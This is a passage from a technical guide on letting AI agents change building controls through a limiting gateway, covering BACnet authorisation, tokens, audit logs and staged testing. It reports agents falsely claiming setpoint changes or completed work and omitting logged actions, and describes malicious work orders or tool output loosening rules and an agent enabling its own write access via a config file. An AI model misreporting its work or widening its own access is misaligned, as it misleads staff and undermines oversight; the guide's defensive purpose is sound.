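The same mistake is easy to make in a building. A vendor's engineer might give a trial agent a simulated copy of the example building and tell it that nothing it does is real. If the engineer's laptop is still connected to the live control network, the agent may find two sets of points with the same names. A command to "AHU-5 supply temperature" doesn't show whether it will affect the simulation or the real building.

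An owner should treat each network route from the agent's computer as permission to do anything the devices at the other end will accept. The agent's computer usually needs to reach only the gateway and, if the model runs in the cloud, the model provider's service. The network filter should block everything else, including general internet access. An owner who has a simulated copy of the building should keep the simulation on a network with no route to the real building.

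### What BACnet Secure Connect authenticates

In Secure Connect, the newer form of BACnet, each device has a digital certificate signed by the site's certificate authority (*How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC*, 2026). When two devices connect, each checks that this authority signed the other's certificate and that the other device holds the matching private key. They then encrypt their messages. A stranger who plugs a laptop into the network can't join without a certificate.

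This establishes whether a device belongs on the network, but not what it may do there. A certified agent computer that joined to read temperatures could also send a command to a chiller. In an addendum to the BACnet standard, ASHRAE (2024) states that devices inside a Secure Connect network "all have equal authority".

Removing a device is also awkward because building products rarely check whether a certificate has been revoked, according to *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC*. To exclude one suspect device, the article recommends replacing the site's issuer certificate and giving every remaining device a new certificate. An owner who put the agent directly on the network might have to update hundreds of controllers to remove it. If the gateway holds the BACnet certificate instead, and the agent logs in to the gateway with a separate key, an engineer can remove the agent by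 deleting that key.

Encryption protects messages only between one device and the next. Most Secure Connect traffic passes through a hub, which decrypts each message before sending it on. ASHRAE therefore warns that someone who takes over the hub could read, alter or invent messages. Routers also connect Secure Connect to older parts of the building that have no certificates. In *BACnet or “BADnet”?*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed that malformed messages from an older serial cable could pass through the routers and crash the management software on the secure side. They add that most real installations lack the full secure arrangement.

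### Authorisation in the BACnet standard

The BACnet standard now specifies how a controller can authorise individual operations. ASHRAE approved the mechanism in November 2024, and ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) announced it as protocol revision 29. The mechanism is part of the standard's 2024 edition, and ASHRAE's *135-2024 Errata Summary* (2026) makes a small correction to the token request.

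ASHRAE divides operations into open ones, such as reading a public temperature, and protected ones, such as writing a command. A device needs permission for each protected operation. In the version that uses tokens, a setpoint change from the gateway might go like this:

1. The gateway sends the write. The controller refuses it and returns an error that names the missing permission.
2. The gateway asks an authorisation server for a token, giving its own device number, the controller's number and the permission.
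3. The server checks its policies and returns a signed token, possibly with fewer permissions than the gateway requested.
4. The gateway sends the write again with the token. The controller checks the signature, the sender, the times and the permission, then makes the change.

An administrator can instead store the same policy in the controller in advance. This allows older devices that cannot handle tokens to keep working.

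The standard predefines nine permissions. "Adjust" covers setpoints, "control" covers values that drive equipment, and "override" covers actions such as taking a point out of service. A comfort agent's gateway would need "adjust", but not the permissions that cover configuration, installation and the authorisation rules.

These permissions apply to a type of operation on a device. Neither the token nor the stored policy has a standard field for a particular point, a range of values or a priority level. A manufacturer can define additional permissions, such as "meeting-room setpoints only", but other manufacturers' products might not have an equivalent. With the standard permissions alone, a gateway that is allowed to adjust one setpoint on a controller can adjust every setpoint there that requires the same permission.

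The time limits have weaknesses too. A token's start and end times are optional. The controller checks them against its own clock, so if that clock is an hour slow, it accepts a token for an hour after it expires. This is another reason to keep agents away from the command that sets the clock. Controllers don't have to check whether a token has been revoked. The standard token request has no field for an end time, so someone has to set the authorisation server's policy to make the token expire with the grant at 09:30.

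Controllers also can't distinguish between agents behind one gateway. BACnet identifies a device by its device number, which its certificate contains, and every command from the gateway carries the gateway's number. The permissions still limit what an attacker who takes over the gateway can do with its identity. ASHRAE gives the example of a compromised room airflow controller, which could send false data to its air handler but couldn't write to other equipment as if it were the operators' workstation.

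When an error shows that a permission is missing, some devices can request it automatically. This is convenient after a technician changes a controller's settings, but an agent that did this would request more authority after every refused write. The authorisation server should grant only permissions that the current task needs. The standard requires the server to report refusals to a person or a management system.

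### How far products support it

Few products seem to support BACnet authorisation yet. *BACnet AuthRequest Service*, documentation from the BACnet software vendor Chipkin, says that authorisation is optional and that most devices declare no support for it. Chipkin lists it as a future feature of its own products. This is one vendor's account and gives no survey figures, but the certification timetable also suggests that support is limited.

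BACnet Testing Laboratories (BTL) certifies BACnet products. As of July, the timetable in BTL's *Testing Policies* (2026) gives no date for a revision 29 test plan. The latest test package covers revision 27 and is dated 1 November 2026 in BTL's *Test Documentation*. BTL can still certify a newer product with interim tests, which it prepares case by case, so support is possible before the full tests exist.

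BTL also sets a minimum revision for newly submitted products, normally one whose test plan has been available for at least four years. That minimum will be revision 23 from January 2027. Revision 29 therefore can't become the minimum before 2031, and even then a product could meet it without supporting authorisation, because the feature is optional. A buyer who wants authorisation should name it in the purchase contract and request a demonstration. Most existing buildings will need a gateway for many years.

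### Putting a task's limits in a token

The agent also needs a credential to present to the gateway. Web services commonly use OAuth, a standard way of issuing access tokens. A token's permissions are often short labels such as "calendar.read". Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, allows structured entries instead. Each entry has a type and can list locations, actions and other details that the service's designer defines. A gateway's designer could define a type for building-control grants whose entries hold nearly everything in the pre-cooling example.

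| Limit | Standard BACnet token | OAuth token with a structured entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The gateway, by device number | The comfort agent |
| Points | Any that need the same permission on the listed controllers | 12 setpoints, by device and object number |
| Values | No field | 20.5 to 22.0 °C |
| Steps and waiting time | No field | 0.5 °C, at least 15 minutes apart |
| Priority level | No field | 12 |
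| Period | 06:30 to 09:30, by the controller's clock | 06:30 to 09:30, by the gateway's clock |

The extension only provides a place for these limits. The gateway still needs code to interpret each field, and two vendors could easily use different names for the same limit. A token also can't track past actions. It can contain a rule that steps must be 15 minutes apart, but the gateway has to store the time of the last step.

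Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. They are a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' messages and writes replies, because the agent might reveal its token. BACnet's tokens work only for the device they name, so ASHRAE doesn't treat them as secret. An issuer can give OAuth tokens similar protection by tying them to the agent's private key.

Capability tokens address the confused deputy problem somewhat differently. Each token specifies the equipment and the permitted action, and the gateway accepts a command only if the accompanying token covers it. When the office manager on floor 5 asks for weekend cooling, the agent has to present the tenant's token, which covers only working hours, so the gateway rejects the command regardless of the agent's broader authority. This protection depends on the agent's software keeping one person's token out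 of another's session.

Some capability tokens also let the holder add limits without contacting the issuer. In a design called a macaroon, the gateway computes a signature from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a limit, such as "east side only", the holder uses the current signature as the key to compute a new one from the added text, then passes on only the new signature. The recipient can't recover the old signature, so the limit can't be removed. The gateway, which has the secret key, repeats the calculation and rejects the token if any limit is missing or altered. A main agent could narrow its grant for a sub-agent this way.

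### Checking each tool call against a policy

*Progent* (2025) describes similar software for agents in general, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before the tool runs. A developer can add it around an agent's existing tools or run it as a separate program between the agent and the model. Rules can allow or forbid a call depending on the values in it, and can specify what happens when a call is blocked. For the pre-cooling task, a rule might allow the setpoint tool only for the 12 zones and only for values between 20.5 and 22.0 °C.

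An engineer can write general rules in advance, and a language model can add rules for each request and decide whether the rules need to change after a tool returns a result. Changing rules mid-task suits an office agent that discovers halfway through which file it needs. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that malicious text in a tool's result could cause an update that loosens the rules. It adds that handwritten rules are prone to error, and that checks on tool calls do not prevent harmful text in the agent's answers.

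Building operators can avoid the first problem by letting the model propose narrower rules but never wider ones. Templates like the one for pre-cooling should also keep handwritten rules manageable. Harmful text remains a problem because staff may act on it.

How much these checks hinder the agent depends heavily on how well the rules fit the task. In the office tests described earlier, the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks with Hossain and colleagues' automatic gate, but the permissions that Noyan's model predicted were too narrow for many tasks.

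### What an existing BACnet server for agents provides

Software made to connect agents to building controls may not provide these limits. The open-source program from jscott3201, which lacks the write checks discussed earlier, also does little to tell agents apart. It connects agents to BACnet through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for giving models access to tools.

The May 2026 version has separate tools for finding devices, reading properties and writing them, but the write tool is general. Once someone enables writing, only the controllers' own limits restrict what the agent can write.

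The program can require a key for network connections, but the owner has to set one. All agents that connect share that key, so the program can't apply different limits to a comfort agent and a maintenance agent. The program also has a single device number on the BACnet network, so controllers can't distinguish the agents either. Support for Secure Connect was still planned.

By default, the agent's software starts the program on the same computer, using a list of options in a file. One start-up option turns writing on even if the separate settings file is set to "read only". An agent that could edit files on that computer could add this option to the list and have write access the next time the program started.

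Later versions may fix some of this, and the program is still useful for translating between an agent and BACnet. An owner who uses it should run it on a separate computer, set a key, and put a gateway that enforces the grant's limits between it and the controllers.

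## Recording and checking what the agent did

When a tenant complains that floor 6 was freezing last Tuesday, the owner needs to know whether the agent caused it. The records should show who asked for the change, which agent and model version acted, which grant allowed it, what the agent requested, what the gateway refused, what the plant did and whether it returned to normal. The agent's summary is not enough, because agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported setpoint changes they had never made.

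### One record for one command

This record covers the agent's first command to zone 7 on floor 6 during the pre-cooling task.

| Question | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The events manager, by name | The messaging system's login |
| Which agent acted? | The comfort agent, with its software version | The agent's key and the register |
| Which model? | Its name and exact version | The model provider, through the agent's software |
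| Under which grant? | Grant 118, approved by the duty engineer on Monday at 16:25 | The approval server |
| What did the agent request? | 21.5 °C for the zone 7 setpoint, at 06:30:02 | The gateway |
| Did the request pass? | Yes, every check | The guard |
| What did the gateway send? | A write of 21.5 °C at level 12, at 06:30:03; the controller acknowledged it | The gateway |
| What did the point hold? | 22.0 °C before; 21.5 °C at 06:30:08 and 06:32:03 | The gateway's read-back |
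| What did the plant do? | The damper opened from 20% to 35%; the room went from 22.4 to 22.1 °C by 06:45 | The supervisory server's history |
| Did the point return to normal? | Yes: level 12 empty and setpoint at 22.0 °C at 09:29 | A later entry by the gateway |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed record format for AI agents, separately records the action a model proposed, the command that ran, and the command's observed effect. The proposed action and the command can differ even when everything works. For example, if the agent requested level 8, the gateway would still write at level 12, and an engineer who had only the request would look in the wrong slot. The format also includes a hash of the agent's software and tools, which is a short code computed from the files that changes with almost any change to them. An engineer can compare the hashes from two incidents to tell whether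 the supplier updated the agent between them.

The log entry for a refused request needs the same fields, plus the rule the request broke. If the log held only accepted commands, an agent that had tried fifty forbidden writes would look the same as one that had tried none.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that stores the evidence for each action before the action can run. If a gateway does this and then loses power, an engineer will find an entry with no result and know to check that point's current value. The paper calls the resulting trail complete, but in a building it would cover only commands that pass through the gateway. A full or broken log store would also stop the agent from sending new commands, which is acceptable for a comfort task. Even then, the gateway should still release existing commands and record the releases afterwards.

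Nobody should be able to edit an entry once it exists, so the gateway adds the read-backs and the release as new entries with the same command number.

### Comparing the agent, the gateway and the plant

The agent's account consists of its messages and its list of tool calls. The gateway logs the requests it receives, the guard's decisions and the commands it sends. The plant's evidence consists of controller values and physical measurements such as room temperature. An auditor should take this evidence from the supervisory server's history where possible, because the server collects it independently of the gateway. Otherwise, a fault in the gateway could corrupt both its log and the plant's evidence.

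| Agent's account | Gateway's log | Plant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Accepted | Changed | The command worked |
| Changed | No request | Unchanged | A false report, or a request lost before the gateway |
| Changed | Refused | Unchanged | The agent misreported a refusal |
| Changed | Accepted | Unchanged | A higher-priority command, or a controller that reversed or ignored the write |
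| No mention | Accepted | Changed | The agent left the change out of its report |
| No mention | No request | Changed | An operator, a schedule or a write that bypassed the gateway |

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found that agents' final reports often left out, and sometimes denied, actions that independent system logs had recorded.

Suppose the agent falsely tells the events manager at 07:05 that all 12 zones are at 20.5 °C. The three sources agree on 11 zones but not on zone 7.

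| Zone 7 | 06:30 | 06:45 | 07:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | 21.5 °C | 21.0 °C | 20.5 °C |
| Gateway's log | Write accepted | Write accepted | No request |
| Setpoint in the server's history | 21.5 °C | 21.0 °C | 21.0 °C |

The engineer first checks whether the gateway lost an entry. The gateway numbers its entries consecutively, and there is no gap around 07:00. The room's temperature cannot show whether the setpoint changed, because five minutes is too short for a half-degree setpoint change to have a clear effect. The agent's list of tool calls contains 11 writes at 07:00, so the model never made the twelfth call and its report was false. If the list had contained 12, one request would have been lost on its way to the gateway.

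The engineer corrects the message to the events manager. The agent may still request the missing step while the grant is active. The harm is trivial in this case, but if staff believed a similar false report that all zones were back to normal, a room could stay cold all night. *StateGate* (2026), a method for keeping agents on track during long tasks, avoids relying on such reports by keeping an official state that the agent cannot edit, separate from the progress it claims. For pre-cooling, the agent may report that it has finished, but only the gateway can close the grant.

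Telling the agent to check its own work would help less than one might expect. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports of completion in a task where a file had to reach a target location within 30 seconds. In six cases the agent had checked, found nothing and reported success anyway. In four it had looked at the total size of the folder and mistaken that for the file. In five the file arrived too late, and in one the agent had not checked at all. A building agent could make an error like the folder one if it saw the average temperature of floor 6 fall and concluded that every zone had changed.

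*Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software through its screens, also requires evidence that the agent caused the change and that nothing else changed. The value before the write is important for showing that the agent caused the change, because without it the agent could be credited with lowering a setpoint that an operator had already lowered. To check that nothing else changed, the auditor can compare points outside the grant, such as the setpoints on floor 5, with their schedules.

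An accepted command may also do nothing, as with Verush's lighting test. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent ran a laboratory coating machine whose control software accepted one command but discarded it without logging it, so the caller believed a power supply was on when it was off. The paper also warns that the readings an agent receives can be out of date without any sign of it. An auditor should therefore check that a normal-looking temperature has a recent timestamp and still varies a little, since a failed sensor can report 21.9 °C for weeks.

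### Protecting the record

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that systems often log an agent's action as if the user had performed it. The paper recommends a credential that names both the person and the agent, so that the log can include both. The gateway should take the agent's identity from its key, never from its messages. In one physical-equipment trial in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), an agent's configuration initially lacked the device identity, so the agent used a local identifier instead. An auditor could easily mistake the two identifiers for two different devices.

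The clocks must also agree. CSF Tools' *SC-45* reproduces a NIST requirement to synchronise clocks and lists it in the low, moderate and high baselines for OT. A controller clock that gains two seconds a day will be a minute fast after a month. If it is five minutes fast, a write made at 09:27 will appear in its log at 09:32, after the grant expired. Where a controller cannot keep accurate time, NIST suggests using a separate system as the authoritative time source. The gateway can also log each controller's clock reading once a day so that an auditor can correct the controller's timestamps. The gateway should store its own times in UTC, because 01:30 local time can occur twice on the night the clocks go back.

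When logs leave the control network over a one-way link, as government guidance recommends, the gateway receives no confirmation that an entry arrived. The gateway should therefore keep a local copy and send a short entry every few minutes, even when nothing has happened. The log server can then alert staff if a sequence number is missing or the entries stop.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. Each entry includes a hash of its own text together with the previous entry's hash:

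hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 5,214, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. If they replace the stored hash too, entry 5,215 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute every later hash, so the owner needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests a public log or ledger, but for an office building, emailing it to the property manager every day would probably be enough. An entry that was false when it was written will still have a valid hash, so the chain cannot show that entries are true.

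ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete logs. The same rules should cover the gateway's administrator, who could otherwise widen a limit and then delete the record of the change.

### What older controllers cannot record

According to NIST, older OT equipment generally has no audit tools. NIST suggests looking for evidence in other systems, such as the historian, firewall logs and physical security systems, and reviewing equipment by hand where nobody can collect records. In a building, an engineer might compare the controllers' settings with the approved list once a month.

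BACnet has had standard audit logging since 2018. One object in a device reports selected operations and another stores the reports. Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* tells users to check that their device supports the feature and has enough storage, and to set up the collection themselves. Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is* lists capturing actual records as a future feature of the company's own software. Chipkin's *What the Audit Reporter Object Is* explains that an engineer can also limit the reports to certain priority levels. A filter set to levels 1 to 8 to track operators would miss everything an agent writes at level 12.

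Network monitoring fills part of the gap. A passive tap copies messages as they cross the network. CISA's *ICSNPP-BACnet*, a free add-on for the network monitoring program Zeek, turns these copies into logs. For an ordinary write, it records the time, the sender's network address, the object, the property and the new value.

The monitoring tool does not list the priority level among its fields or identify users or agents, so a reviewer cannot tell from the log whether the agent or an operator wrote a value of 21.0 °C if both used the same address. It logs details for only about 30% of the request types that expect a reply, and only basic header information for the rest. An owner should test whether it captures the values in a request that writes several points at once. One of its logs has a field for the password sent with a restart command, so the monitoring data also need protection.

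The tap also misses changes made at a wall thermostat, messages between controllers on the same serial cable, and values a controller writes to its own points on a schedule. It cannot read encrypted BACnet Secure Connect traffic. Its main advantage is that it can detect writes that bypass the gateway, which the gateway's log cannot. An attacker can fake a sender's address on an ordinary BACnet network, but CISA and its co-authors note that monitoring how often each device sends messages can help detect this.

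### What to alert on immediately

| Event | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A write outside any grant | A write on the network that matches no active grant and no other approved sender | Suspend the agent if it could be responsible; otherwise find the sender |
| Repeated refusals | Five in a row, or one for a point the agent must never write | Suspend the grant |
| An override that outlives its grant | Level 12 not empty two minutes after expiry | Release it again and call the duty engineer |
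| A gap in the log | A missing number, or no entries for ten minutes | Stop new writes by the agent |

Many refused commands are reasonable attempts, as in Joo and Kim's trial, so staff would soon learn to ignore alerts if every refusal triggered one. Even a single attempt to reset a freeze switch warrants an alert, because no legitimate task needs that reset.

The override alert should exclude commands that a renewed grant has taken over. For points without a priority array, the gateway has to compare the value with the schedule instead.

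CISA and its co-authors describe two ways to detect abnormal behaviour. Software can learn what is normal from past data, or engineers can define valid behaviour in advance. The past data has to cover every way the plant operates, and software trained only on data from May might flag the first cold morning of October as an attack. The second method suits agents better because grants already define what an agent may do. It still produces false alarms, for example when a contractor connects a laptop to commission a new fan and nobody has registered the work.

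### What to review periodically

The gateway can easily find unused permissions by comparing each template with the commands sent under it. If the agent never writes to zones 11 and 12 over three mild months, the engineer could remove them from the template, but the agent may need them in a heatwave. It may be better to wait until the log covers a summer and a winter, unless the permission could cause serious harm.

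Each exception, such as a wider range for one event, should have a reason and an end date. If the same exception appears six times, the reviewing engineer should probably change the template. The engineer should close any exception that has no end date, and should also compare the owners of grants, scheduled changes and agents with the current staff list, because people change jobs without telling whoever runs the gateway.

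Automatic comparison cannot determine whether a permitted command made sense, so someone has to read a sample of the records. Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. If one command in a hundred were poor, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 300. Most of the sample should therefore come from unusual cases, such as values close to a limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly give priority to cases where a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. A few random records are still useful for finding problems nobody thought to look for.

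### Log volume and privacy

The pre-cooling task produces 36 writes and 12 releases. At two kilobytes each, the records take up less than 100 kilobytes. Network monitoring produces far more. If the supervisory server reads all 400 zone setpoints individually every ten seconds, it makes about 3.5 million reads a day, and the monitor logs nearly 7 million lines including the replies. The owner can keep every write and replace the full records of reads with hourly counts for each sender after a few days.

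The model may also read the same text repeatedly. If an agent received a 45,000-character plant description, like the one in Joo and Kim's study, 96 times a day, logging every copy would add over four megabytes of text daily. The log can instead store the description once and refer to it by its hash.

The records contain personal information, including who complained, which rooms people booked and when they left. They can also reveal health details, such as when someone asks for more heat after an operation. The owner can replace names with numbers, store the list of names separately, and let only the duty engineer and the auditor look people up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also suggests encrypting selected fields and setting retention limits. Command records should probably be kept for at least a year, to cover both the heating and cooling seasons, but the text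 of a complaint may be needed for only a few weeks.

Deleting a message could break the hash chain, so the gateway can keep messages in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. Someone could still guess a short message such as "room 7 is too cold" and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the one in the chain. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing prevents this if the owner deletes the number along with the message.

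### How much weight to give the agent's reasons

If people ask after an incident why the agent acted, the model can always produce an explanation, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match what caused the action. In the trials in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, agents changed their control designs from one application to the next, and the records showed the differences but did not establish what prompted them. The agents also sometimes claimed to have verified more of their work than they had checked.

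Guidance differs on whether to keep a model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out, while ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring it and flagging any mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it does. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning for a short time and use it only to decide what to investigate. For example, if the agent wrote that 180 people had booked floor 6, an auditor can check the calendar as it stood that morning. A match would make the agent's explanation more plausible, but it would not prove that the booking caused the command.

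A replay can provide better evidence. Suppose an engineer suspects that a malicious work order made the agent lower the setpoints. The engineer can disconnect the model from the plant and run it 20 times on the saved inputs, then 20 times with the work order removed. If it lowers the setpoints 18 times with the work order and once without, the work order was probably the cause. One run of each would not be enough, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts. The replay also works only if the owner kept the inputs and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

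## Testing an agent and deciding whether to widen its authority

An agent new to a building should start without write access and gain it in steps. The owner needs to know whether the agent's choices are sensible and whether the gateway blocks the ones that aren't. The gateway's limits have to pass their tests before the agent's first live write, because nobody yet knows how good the agent's choices will be.

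### From replay to wider writes

In a replay, the agent receives recorded readings, messages and alarms up to some past moment and proposes what to do next. The engineer has to cut off every source at that moment, including the maintenance log, or the agent may read the answer. The cases should include ordinary mornings as well as past faults, and each needs several runs because the agent's answers vary. It helps to try a simple fixed rule on the same cases, such as "cool floor 6 before any booking of more than 100 people". If the rule does as well as the agent, the owner doesn't need an agent for that job.

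A simulation can show how the building would have responded to the agent's command. A replay can't, because the records contain only the building's response to what people and controllers actually did. A simulation also lets the engineer try a hard frost or a chiller failure without risk, but simulators can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the best score, and is not a language model. The team first trained it on a simulator built from a hotel's records. In such records, open valves go with hot rooms, because the existing controls open the valves when rooms are hot. On some units, the simulator copied this pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units,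 it predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the real data.

*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) calls simulation-first testing "necessary but not sufficient", because occupants are unpredictable and equipment wears out. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that a simulation also can't establish how quickly a real relay responds. It therefore makes sense to test the agent with a spare controller on a bench before connecting it to live data. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, plans a similar hardware stage.

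Next, the agent runs in shadow mode, reading live data and drafting changes while the existing controls run the plant. Ali and colleagues have run their controller this way on 104 units in one hotel since 19 September 2026. The trial soon exposed problems with the data. The fans in the room units were off in 23% of the live readings, although the exported history had shown them as always on, and a faulty meter made it impossible to judge energy use. The researchers also confirmed that none of the writes in the building's records came from the controller. An owner should do the same check rather than rely on a status screen, because in one of the researchers' tests the software labelled 78 of the 104 units "active" while it was still holding back their commands.

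Shadow mode cannot show whether an unapplied draft would have worked. If engineers apply only the drafts they like, the results are little help in judging the rest. A high approval rate is also weak evidence that the drafts are good, since tired reviewers approve out of habit.

The first live writes could go to one zone setpoint on floor 6 while an engineer is on site. Ali and colleagues plan to compare alternate days with and without their controller. They estimate that measuring a 10% energy saving even roughly takes about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. A heavy concrete building may need alternate weeks instead of days, because one day's cooling still affects the next. One zone's saving would be too small to detect at the building's meter, so the decision to move to the next stage has to depend on whether the commands were sensible and the gateway reversed them on time.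 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, allows full deployment only after tests of rollback and monitoring, so the engineer should cut the agent off mid-task at least once.

After that, the owner can expand the number of zones, the range or the hours, one at a time. The air handler in the example building ignores the first two cooling requests, so before allowing all 12 zones, the owner has to run a trial with at least three to detect any effect on floor 5. The owner also needs separate evidence for each kind of task. He and Jazizadeh's home-energy prototype was right on 97% of tasks that tested its memory but only 49% of cost estimates.

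These are possible criteria for the example building:

| Stage | What the agent can change | Evidence for moving on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | Does better than a simple rule on 100 past cases, with ten runs of each and no dangerous proposal | A dangerous proposal: correct the cause and repeat every case, with new ones added |
| Simulation | Simulated points | Handles a frost, a heatwave and a failed sensor; the limits pass every test on a spare controller | Results that depend on an error in the simulator |
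| Live reading, drafts only | Nothing | Four weeks of drafts that an engineer would have applied; no writes on the network | Drafts that cite readings the plant never produced |
| One zone setpoint | One floor 6 setpoint, by up to 1.5 °C | Three months without a bad command; every command released on time | A bad command, or an operator who has to step in |
| Wider bounded writes | Three zones, then 12 | The same evidence again at each step | An effect outside the permitted zones |

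An agent should return to an earlier stage automatically where software can detect the trigger. Ali and colleagues' controller can leave shadow mode after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it returns to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. The automatic return is worth copying, but an office owner would want far stricter thresholds.

If the agent sends a poor command that the limits allow, only that agent needs to go back to drafting. If a command that the limits should have blocked reaches a controller, the fault is in the gateway, and the owner should suspend every agent that uses it.

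### Testing the limits

Normal operation leaves many of an agent's limits untested, because an agent that works properly may never request an extreme value. In Joo and Kim's live runs, for example, no request triggered the limits on permitted range or waiting time. An engineer therefore has to deliberately send requests that break the limits, from a test program that uses the agent's key.

For the pre-cooling grant, which covers 12 zones from 06:30 to 09:30 and values from 20.5 to 22.0 °C, the tests might include these:

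| What the engineer does | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Writes to the supply-air temperature setpoint, then to a thirteenth zone | The gateway refuses both, and nothing reaches a controller |
| Requests 20.4 °C, 22.1 °C, a blank and "not a number" | The gateway refuses each one |
| Requests 21.5 °C at priority level 5 | The gateway refuses it or writes it at level 12 |
| Sends a write one second after the grant expires, with the agent's clock an hour slow | The gateway refuses it, and all 12 zones are back on schedule |
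| Delays a write so that it reaches the controller after the release | The gateway finds the late command and releases it |
| Sends two requests together when the grant allows one more change | The gateway accepts only one |
| Revokes the grant between two steps | The gateway refuses the next step and releases the zones |
| Unplugs the cable between the gateway and the controllers | The building's own control program takes over when the heartbeat stops |
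| Switches the gateway off at 08:00 and on again at 10:00 | The gateway releases the expired commands before it accepts new ones |

"Not a number" is a value that software produces when a calculation fails. In most programming languages, any test for whether it is greater or less than another number returns false, so a guard that refuses values below 20.5 or above 22.0 would let it through.

A refusal can also hide a broken rule. If the setpoint is 22.0 °C and the engineer requests 15 °C, the step limit blocks the request even if the range check doesn't work. The engineer should lower the setpoint to 20.5 °C and then request 20.4 °C, so that only the range check can refuse the request. The engineer should then confirm the reason for the refusal in the log, and use the controller's values and a record of network traffic to confirm that the refused request didn't get through.

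To test a ban on resetting the freeze switch, it is enough to try resetting a dummy point on the spare controller that has the same entry in the gateway's list. Nobody should try this on the real switch, because if the ban failed, the test would cause the damage the ban is meant to prevent.

The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) recommends testing each protection alone, then testing the whole system under normal load, simultaneous attacks and failing resources. To test a building this way, an engineer might disconnect the approval server while an operator is overriding a zone and the supervisory server is reading every point.

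The limits are fixed code, so even one wrong result in these tests is a defect to fix, no matter how many requests the gateway handled correctly. Testing an agent's choices requires statistics because those choices vary.

### What 300 good commands show

Suppose the agent has sent 300 live commands and an engineer has judged every one sensible. If each command is independent and has a probability p of being bad, the chance of 300 good ones in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

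p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If an agent carries out 300 commands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that would take more commands. At 50 commands a day, a 1% failure rate means one bad command every two days on average.

For longer runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of commands. If the agent issues commands at a steady pace, a trial without failures therefore rules out only failures that would occur more than about three times in a period of that length.

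| Trial without a failure | Commands at 50 a day | 95% upper bound | Failures it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 0.2% | One every ten days |
| 90 days | 4,500 | 0.07% | One a month |
| 3 years | 54,750 | 0.005% | One a year |

This is the reason for the three-month trial of one zone. A bad command once a month is tolerable if the worst result is a cold meeting room, but not if it stops a chiller. No trial of practical length could show that an agent is safe enough to stop chillers without approval.

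The calculation also assumes that the owner counts every attempt. An agent that fails on 1% of commands has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. If the supplier adjusts something irrelevant after each failed trial and starts again, the chance of at least one perfect trial in ten is about 40%. An owner should therefore ask how many trials came before the successful one.

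Commands are rarely independent. When the agent pre-cools floor 6, it sends the same change to 12 zones because of one calendar entry, and if it misreads the entry, all 12 commands are wrong. If every decision sends 12 commands, 300 commands represent only 25 decisions, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 11% per decision. At about four decisions a day, the trial results are still consistent with a bad decision as often as every two days, but each would affect 12 zones. The days are also related, so six mild days in May provide almost no evidence of how the agent behaves in a frost.

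Published tests also repeat a small number of distinct cases many times. Jiang and colleagues report 3,975 runs of their simulated building agents, which came from running 53 test cases with 25 combinations of models in each of three designs. Joo and Kim ran 1,304 trials in their main evaluation, all based on nine tasks. They calculated their uncertainty by resampling the tasks, so their estimate of the plant description's benefit stayed very uncertain despite the number of trials. More repeats of the same nine tasks would have done little to reduce that uncertainty.

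Changing the model weakens the evidence further. If the provider replaces the model after the 200th command, only 100 commands come from the current one, and the upper bound rises to 3%. Neubauer and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update models without notice, so the owner may not know about the change.

### Advice only, or limited writes

Even an agent that passes its early tests may not need write access. In their September 2026 review, Neubauer and colleagues recommend that language models advise and that conventional methods control the plant. These methods include fixed rules, reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building. For continuous control, they specify "LLM advisory only; physics layer decides". A language model could still explain the controller's actions, translate an operator's wishes into controller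 settings, or suggest occasional adjustments.

None of the 66 studies was rated ready for use now, a rating that required sustained or repeated operation under human oversight. Three were rated near-term and 63 research only. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation and one used past data from a real building. The other two both describe the Yokohama office trial. In one of the simulations, the controller for a hospital's chillers saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy.

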